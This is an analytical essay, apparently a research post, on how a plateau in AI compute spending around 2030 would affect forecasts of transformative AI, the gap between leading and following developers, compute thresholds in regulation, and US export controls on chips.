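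Globaia reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next 12 months, though METR's view changed several times during the investigation. That outlook runs to late 2027, and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about 4x a year, so we can't infer from it how well AI-assisted research would do on a flat budget.

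## What a slowdown implies for forecasts of transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If its arrival depends mainly on compute, it is more likely to come in a year when compute grows 4x than in one when it grows 1.4x. A plateau in spending would therefore leave a large share of the probability in the few years before the plateau and spread the rest thinly over decades.

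### Counting orders of magnitude instead of years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used to doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come soon, because it seemed arbitrary to single out one decade. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that because we don't know how much effective compute AGI needs, we should spread our uncertainty over orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute rather than over years. Moore's law at its best delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade. Aschenbrenner expected about five in the four years after GPT-4 and more than ten over the whole decade.

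Much of that growth can happen only once. Spending on one system can rise from $1 million to $100 billion or even $1 trillion, but after that it can't grow much faster than the economy. Specializing chips for AI is also a one-time gain. Algorithmic progress should slow too once most of the people who could work on AI already do. Aschenbrenner expected a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. He thought reasonable people could disagree about the median date for transformative AI, but that the most likely year should fall around the end of this decade.

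Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* argues that the yearly chance of AI crossing a transformative threshold falls once growth in training compute slows. If AI hasn't crossed it by then, doing so could take decades. This claim is narrower than Aschenbrenner's and easier to defend, because it doesn't require AGI to be likely this decade.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster is sure that transformative AI needs somewhere between zero and six more orders of magnitude of training compute, and considers every point in that range equally likely. Then

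probability per year = log₁₀(yearly growth in compute) ÷ 6

If training compute grows 4x a year, it gains 0.60 orders of magnitude annually, so the chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year is 10%. Growth of 1.4x a year adds 0.15 orders of magnitude and lowers that chance to 2.4%.

Now suppose that compute grows 4x a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, and 1.4x a year after that. The first four years cover 2.4 orders of magnitude, which contain 40% of the probability. Compute growth takes almost 25 more years to cover the other 60%. The slowdown delays the median date by about three years, from the end of 2031 to early 2035, and the 90th-percentile date by more than 15 years, from 2035 to 2051.

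A forecaster who also counts better methods should use effective compute. If six orders of magnitude of effective compute were enough, growth at the earlier figure of 14x a year would give a 19% chance each year, with three-quarters of the probability falling before 2031. A forecaster who expects methods to contribute this much might have started with a wider range, so the last two rows of the table use twelve orders of magnitude.

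| What happens after 2030 | Yearly chance before 2031 | Yearly chance afterward | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plateau, compute only | 10% | 10% | 2031 | 2035 |
| Plateau, compute only | 10% | 2.4% | 2035 | 2051 |
| Plateau, methods still improve 3.5x a year | 9.6% | 5.8% | 2033 | 2040 |
| Plateau, methods slow to 1.4x a year | 9.6% | 2.4% | 2035 | 2052 |

The width of the range sets the level of the yearly chances but not the factor by which they fall. That factor is about four if algorithmic progress slows along with compute, as in the proportional model of Whitfill and colleagues, and only 1.7 if it continues at full speed. So the long tail depends mostly on whether algorithmic progress slows.

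The early peak depends on the assumption that transformative AI might need very little additional compute. A forecaster who thinks it needs at least three more orders of magnitude, and counts only compute, would assign no probability to dates before 2035. For that forecaster, the same plateau would delay every possible date and produce no peak. Compute grows faster before a plateau than after it, but this doesn't establish that compute will reach the amount transformative AI needs before the plateau begins.

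### How forecasting models treat the slowdown

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario's *Compute Forecast*, which ends in December 2027, before any likely plateau, projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4x a year, with the world's total growing 2.25x and the company's share growing 1.5x.

The group's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), includes slower growth in compute. It estimates how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding by extending METR's time-horizon trend, then simulates how quickly a leading developer gets there. Growth in both compute and staff slows in later years. With median settings, AI that outperforms a company's whole coding staff arrives in December 2031, about five years later than in the faster version of the earlier model:

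| Change since the earlier model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research also needs compute for experiments | 1 year |
| Other estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Slower growth in inputs therefore explains only about a fifth of the change in the median, but it probably matters more for the late dates. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Lifland had made the model's late dates later to allow for mistakes and data shortages, so compute isn't the only reason the 90% date is so late. But in a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that uncertainty spreads over more years in late scenarios partly because its projections have compute and staff growing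 more slowly over time.

A plateau could also affect how long it takes to get from automated coding to superintelligence. When a commenter changed a setting so that AI automated coding later, this interval rose from 2.7 years to more than four. A member of the team then delayed the milestone to around 2040 in other ways, again got about four years, and guessed that slower compute growth was the main cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, isn't sure this is right. If the milestone comes late, developers will have accumulated a huge stock of chips by then, which might make the final stage extremely fast.

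Forecasts moved earlier in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with compute. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Both shifts, of roughly a year and a half, are larger than the delay from slower growth in inputs.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group hadn't changed its compute projections by the middle of the year, although a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had come to expect more capex. The group's model gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Even his lower figures average about 17 percentage points a year until 2030 and 4 points a year over the next five years,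 much like the early peak and long tail in the worked example. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

### If AI automates AI research

One objection to the long tail is that progress might not need more compute. Aschenbrenner suggested that millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. If they did so just before or during a plateau, the plateau would hardly matter. Whitfill and colleagues can't test this possibility because their model assumes it doesn't happen.

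Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would speed up by itself while compute and human staff stayed fixed. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates only if

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

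Each term is a ratio of percentage changes. The return to research, for example, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9%, which is still below that threshold but has been rising. They describe both the data and the model as very uncertain.

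A feedback loop that falls short would still reduce the slowdown during a plateau. At 9% instead of 15%, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. If it stayed at that strength, algorithmic progress would eventually be about 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale (1 ÷ (1 − 0.6)) as it would be with growth in the other inputs alone. Progress that would have slowed to 1.4x a year would settle near 2.3x. In the worked example with twelve orders of magnitude, the yearly chance during the plateau would be 4.3% instead of 2.4%.

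### If experiments need more compute

The main reply is that automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and a flat budget limits how many experiments they can run. In the AI Futures Project's model, having a hundred times as many coders working in parallel helps only about as much as having coders who work ten times as fast. The extra code then can't be tested until chips are available. The modelers are extremely unsure how tight this limit is. Their 90% range for how much unlimited coding labor would multiply the speed of research runs from 2 to about 200.

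In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) thinks that if Anthropic replaced its whole staff with AI, progress might only double, or might become 10 or 20 times as fast. Wiblin gives historical reasons to expect the low end. Anthropic's research team grew from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up progress. A researcher also told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet the field has advanced at a roughly constant pace.

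In October, after Wiblin recorded the episode, METR found that Anthropic was probably already progressing twice as fast. This makes it less likely that full automation would have only a small effect, though Anthropic wasn't on a flat budget.

How well labor can replace experiments is still unknown. An earlier attempt to measure this from changes in relative prices was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Lifland expects companies with abundant AI labor to choose research that needs less compute, a shift that past data wouldn't show. AI could also learn more from each experiment by developing better research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In 38% of the AI Futures Project's 2025 simulations, better taste alone was enough to make progress accelerate after AI had automated all research. In the median simulation it wasn't, and each doubling of research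 speed took about 20% longer than the one before.

An acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with algorithms that are easy to check, and some of these have limited room to improve. For example, if the code that runs on a chip is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Progress would then slow again unless AI also learned to improve the harder parts of training.

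Automated research seems likely to shorten the tail, but the evidence is too weak to assume the tail would disappear. AI might also raise the residual rate by helping to design better chips and build factories faster. The AI Futures Project's model doesn't include this effect, and Halstead thinks including it would make a gap of more than five years between automated coding and expert-level AI quite unlikely.

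### If AI earns enough to prevent the plateau

The other objection is that spending won't stop rising if AI keeps becoming more useful. In the economic model *GATE* (2025), investment pays for compute, which lets AI automate more work, and the resulting output pays for more investment. Cunningham and colleagues note that the same loop already exists in AI companies, which use their revenue to buy more chips.

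Recent revenue growth shows how hard it would be for this loop to stop. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index, which was rising about 15 points a year. Suppose compute growth fell from 4x to 1.4x a year and progress slowed in proportion, to under 4 points a year. If revenue kept tracking the index this way, it would still grow about 1.75x a year. A developer that spent a constant share of its revenue on compute could raise its compute budget just as fast, so its compute would grow 2.4x a year instead of 1.4x.

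A plateau therefore requires the link between capability and revenue to weaken, or budgets to have grown so far ahead of revenue that they can't rise further until it catches up. Either could happen. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, and some past growth came from raising profit margins and using more chips to serve customers, which can't continue indefinitely.

High revenue would make a plateau in budgets less likely, but compute growth could still slow because chip production takes time to expand. Wiblin expects AI to absorb a huge fraction of the world's chip and memory production by 2030, and the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing only about 20% a year.

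This objection weakens the concentration argument less than it seems to. If AI earns enough to pay for several more years of rapid growth, compute also rises by more orders of magnitude, so the period when transformative AI is likely to arrive lasts longer. And an AI industry that earned a large part of the world's wages would already be close to transformative. The argument is weakest if AI earns trillions of dollars a year but still can't do most research or run a business. Compute could then grow quickly well into the 2030s, with no clear early peak in the probability of transformative AI.

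### A plateau as a cause and as evidence

A plateau in spending can slow AI progress, and it can also be evidence that progress has been disappointing. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* deliberately left out the second effect when estimating how long progress would take to slow. A forecast needs to account for both, because the reason spending stopped rising affects what we should believe about AI.

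Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI is equally likely to be near (current methods need only a little more compute) or far. The chances in the second and third columns are invented for illustration.

| What happens by 2031 | Chance if AI is near | Chance if AI is far | Updated chance that AI is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth slows because chips are scarce | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Growth slows because revenue disappoints | 10% | 50% | 17% |
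| Rapid growth continues | 60% | 20% | 75% |

A chip shortage delays transformative AI but isn't evidence about how much compute it requires. Weak revenue also delays transformative AI, and makes it more likely that the compute required was always far above current levels. Poor sales would usually show up before budgets stopped rising, so a forecaster who had already lengthened their timelines because of them shouldn't do so again when the spending cuts follow.

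At the end of 2025, forecasters at the AI Futures Project said they would shorten their timelines if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026 and lengthen them if it only doubled. Anthropic's annualized revenue had more than quadrupled by May 2026.

### What forecasters with short and long timelines infer

A plateau around 2030 hardly changes the median forecast of people with short timelines. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date for automated coding comes before most estimates of when spending will stop rising, and Wiblin thinks fully automated AI research is plausible in 2028. They infer that the next few years matter most, and that a plateau should mainly reduce confidence in short timelines if those years pass without a breakthrough.

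Forecasters with long timelines can accept the same compute projections and conclude that today's pace is temporary. If transformative AI requires many more orders of magnitude of compute, extending current trends past 2030 makes it seem much closer than it is. Wiblin expects progress toward AGI to become more of a slog if nothing new has sped it up by 2030, though he still thinks a takeoff lasting until the mid-2030s is quite possible.

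Some people with long timelines would reject training compute as a measure of progress toward AGI. They think current models lack abilities that more training won't provide, such as learning from a few examples or having original insights. If AGI requires a new idea, its arrival depends on how many good researchers are looking for that idea and how many experiments they can run. The yearly chance of AGI would then fall less during a plateau, and the years before it would stand out less.

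The two camps should disagree less as a plateau gets closer, because they expect different things to happen before it. In the compute-only example, a forecaster who reached the start of 2031 without seeing transformative AI would have a new median of 2043. If compute were still growing 4x a year, the new median would be the end of 2033.

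## Whether rivals would catch up with the leaders

A spending plateau wouldn't by itself help smaller developers catch up. If every budget stopped rising at once, the leaders would keep the same multiple of their rivals' compute, and rivals would need longer to reach any compute level the leaders had already passed. Rivals would gain ground only if they kept raising their budgets after the leaders stopped, or could copy the leaders' work.

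A plateau affects three gaps differently. The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. The delay is the number of years since the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. The capability gap is the difference in what their models can do.

### Compute ratio and delay

If a leader has *R* times a follower's compute, and both grow by a factor of *g* a year, then

delay = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

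A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute is 1.7 years behind when both grow 4x a year, but 6.8 years behind when both grow 1.4x. The delay would lengthen gradually after spending stopped rising. At first, the follower would be growing 1.4x a year through levels that the leader had passed at 4x a year, so it would fall about nine months further behind each year.

The table compares that case with one in which only the leader stops raising its spending and the follower doubles its budget every year. Cheaper hardware helps both equally, so the leader's tenfold advantage halves each year and disappears in 3.3 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 2).

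| Years after the leader's budget stops rising | Both stop: ratio | Both stop: delay | Follower keeps doubling: ratio | Follower keeps doubling: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10x | 1.7 years | 10x | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 10x | 2.4 years | 5x | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 10x | 3.2 years | 2.5x | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 10x | 3.9 years | 1.25x | 0.7 years |
| 4 | 10x | 4.7 years | Follower ahead | None |

Even the follower that is catching up has a longer delay after two years than at the start, although it has closed most of the gap. Anyone tracking only the delay would miss this progress.

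The best argument that rivals would catch up is that they have more room to increase spending. If no company can afford a training system above $140 billion, a developer building $14 billion systems can still raise its budget tenfold, but only if it has the revenue or investors to fund the increase. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If leaders stopped raising spending because AI revenue had disappointed, investors would probably be wary of their rivals too. A government might keep paying, and Epoch AI sees signs of a stronger push toward AGI in China's latest Five-Year Plan.

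Followers could also run out of money first. If a follower's compute growth fell to 1.4x a year while the leader's stayed at 4x, a tenfold gap would widen to 29-fold after one year and 82-fold after two.

### Wider access and higher performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The *access effect* lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* raises the performance that every developer, including the leader, can get from a given budget. A capability can therefore spread widely while the leader stays ahead.

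The cost of reaching a given capability can fall quickly, which lets more developers reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell about 3.8x a year. For language models, price-performance growth of 1.4x a year and algorithmic progress of 3.5x a year together cut the cost of a fixed capability 4.9x a year. At that rate, a developer could match a $1 billion model for $10 million after about three years. If algorithmic progress also slowed to 1.4x a year, this would take nearly seven years.

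People don't always have to train a model to use its capabilities. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders have also extended their advantage by raising budgets faster than everyone else. A plateau in spending would stop the gap from widening this way but would not narrow it. Smaller developers would catch up in capability if performance reached a ceiling, as it did for recognizing handwritten digits, where accuracy has been above 99% since the early 2000s. But where people compete directly, as in financial trading, a slightly better model could still be worth far more than its rivals.

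### How far behind followers are now

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The gap averages 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and 7 points. It also estimates that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

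The measured gap between rivals and leaders depends on which tests are used. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it looked only two months behind.

In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It took full control of the target program in none of 41 software-exploit tasks, while the best models did so in about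 20.

The lag of leading open-weight models behind the frontier on cyber tasks may have shortened since 2025. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in 2025. Epoch AI, using different tests, estimated 6 to 7 months in October.

Followers are much closer to the leaders in capability than in training compute. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 148 on the capability index. GPT-5 scores 150 and used roughly eleven times as much compute, though that estimate is speculative. Training compute growing 4x a year takes about 21 months to increase elevenfold, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5.

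### Copying the leaders

Better algorithms explain part of the difference, because followers benefit from them too. When effective compute grows 14x a year, a tenfold gap is a delay of only 10 months. Followers can shorten the delay further through distillation, which usually means training on a stronger model's outputs.

Epoch AI thinks distillation can probably shrink the effective compute gap several-fold, but not tenfold, though it calls the evidence patchy. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones using only about 4 billion tokens. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Distilled models often do worse outside the benchmarks they target, and developers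 still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

The table assumes that followers get the leaders' methods immediately, and that distillation turns a tenfold gap into a threefold one.

| Effective compute gap | Delay at the earlier pace (14x a year) | Plateau, methods still improve 3.5x | Plateau, methods slow to 1.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10 months | 17 months | 41 months |
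| Threefold, after distillation | 5 months | 8 months | 20 months |

Five months is close to the measured lag of four months, but the threefold figure is a rough guess, so the match may be a coincidence. If lack of compute is what holds followers back, a plateau would leave the capability gap about the same size, but closing it would take up to four times as long.

Copying also takes time, however much compute a follower has. Followers have to work out what a leader did, then spend perhaps three months on a training run. If these steps cause most of the lag, followers would stay about four months behind during a plateau, but the capability gap would shrink. A leader's effective compute grows 1.9x in three months if it is growing 14x a year, but only 1.2x if compute and methods each improve 1.4x a year.

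Both causes probably contribute, so the lag would lengthen by less than the table implies and the capability gap would narrow somewhat. Leaders could prevent some of this by keeping their strongest models private or selling them only to selected customers. Distillation also can't make a follower's model more capable than the model it copies.

### What keeps leaders ahead

Revenue is probably the leaders' most important advantage. Chinese AI companies earn so much less than OpenAI and Anthropic that they would struggle to match American budgets even if those budgets stopped rising. Leaders can also keep customers after losing a technical advantage, because a company that has built its work around one developer's products has to pay to switch.

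Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta also train frontier models, so some rivals would have to rent chips from companies they compete with.

A follower's main difficulty in catching up is paying for new chips, because the leader's stock of old chips gives it only limited protection. In the earlier example, owners keep chips for five years and spending has just stopped rising. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's installed compute started buying as much as the leader each year, it would have half the leader's total after one year and 83% after three.

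User data could keep leaders ahead for longer. A popular AI service gives its developer a growing record of what people ask for and where its models fail. That record would become more valuable if public text ran short, although rivals can get some of the benefit through distillation.

Leaders may also gain more than rivals from using AI in their own research. Epoch AI notes that they can run more copies of better models, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stayed fixed. Research also requires increasing amounts of compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 improvements to training methods and found that the compute needed to develop the more resource-intensive ones doubled each year. On a flat budget, developers' compute would grow more slowly than that, so smaller developers would be the first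 unable to run such experiments.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws apply stricter rules to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A plateau in spending would keep legal compute thresholds closer to the frontier. If lawmakers set a threshold at the size of today's largest training run, the largest run five years later would be about 1,000 times the threshold if compute grew 4x a year, and about five times the threshold if it grew 1.4x a year.

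More developers would still cross a fixed threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP, because compute would keep getting cheaper. A training run of that size takes about 8 million H100-hours at 35% utilization, which costs $12 to $24 million at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. After ten years of 1.4x annual growth in price-performance, the same run would cost $400,000 to $800,000. A rule that used this threshold to cover a few large companies would then also apply to many small ones.

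Better methods also let developers build strong models without crossing a compute threshold. Kimi K2.5 was trained with just over a quarter of GPT-4's compute and falls below the EU's threshold, but it scores 22 points higher than the original GPT-4 on the capabilities index. This problem would grow more slowly during a plateau only if algorithmic progress also slowed.

A plateau might help oversight by letting regulators watch the same few developers for longer. Pilz and colleagues argue that large compute investors usually discover dangerous capabilities first, so overseeing them can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". A longer lag would extend that time. AISI says the lag in cyber capabilities gives defenders with access to the best closed models a chance to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

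The opposing view is that a slower frontier would make the few leaders less important. If many developers had models nearly as good as the leaders' models, regulators would have far more developers to oversee, and defenders using the best models would have less of an advantage. Models behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Developers can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and users can often remove its safeguards.

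The optimistic view is stronger for capabilities that nobody has developed yet, because a plateau would delay their discovery and probably their spread. It hardly applies to capabilities that open-weight models already have.

### Export controls

US export controls limit the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that Chinese companies can buy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. According to Epoch AI, Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's total would be less computing power than OpenAI's Abilene site has.

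Chinese chips also offer less performance for the money. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much 4-bit performance per dollar as Huawei's best 2026 chip, assuming the Huawei chip costs $20,000. At equal budgets, this difference would put a Chinese developer 11 months behind when compute grows 4x a year, and 3.6 years behind when it grows 1.4x a year. This longer lag is the main reason to think that controls would work better in a plateau.

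China could find it easier to catch up, mainly because the leaders' compute would be growing more slowly. If the largest site kept growing 3.3x a year from Colossus 2's current size, China would need a site with nearly 180 million H100-equivalents to match it in four years. At 1.4x a year, it would need about 6 million. Even that is far beyond current Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's Horinger data center has 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects 141,000 in early 2028. But Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory, the main limit on Huawei's output, is growing quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory supply to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

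Chip smuggling and changes in export policy would matter more if the leaders' compute grew more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, calculates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Those chips would supply half of the 6 million H100-equivalents in the plateau example, but less than 2% of the 180 million.

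A plateau would also weaken one argument against selling chips to China. IFP, another American think tank, argues that each exported H200 currently deprives the United States of more computing power than China gains, because it uses manufacturing capacity that could make better chips for American buyers. If American spending levelled off and factories had spare capacity, exports would no longer take chips away from American developers. Nvidia would have more reason to seek Chinese customers, and each sale would do more to close the gap.
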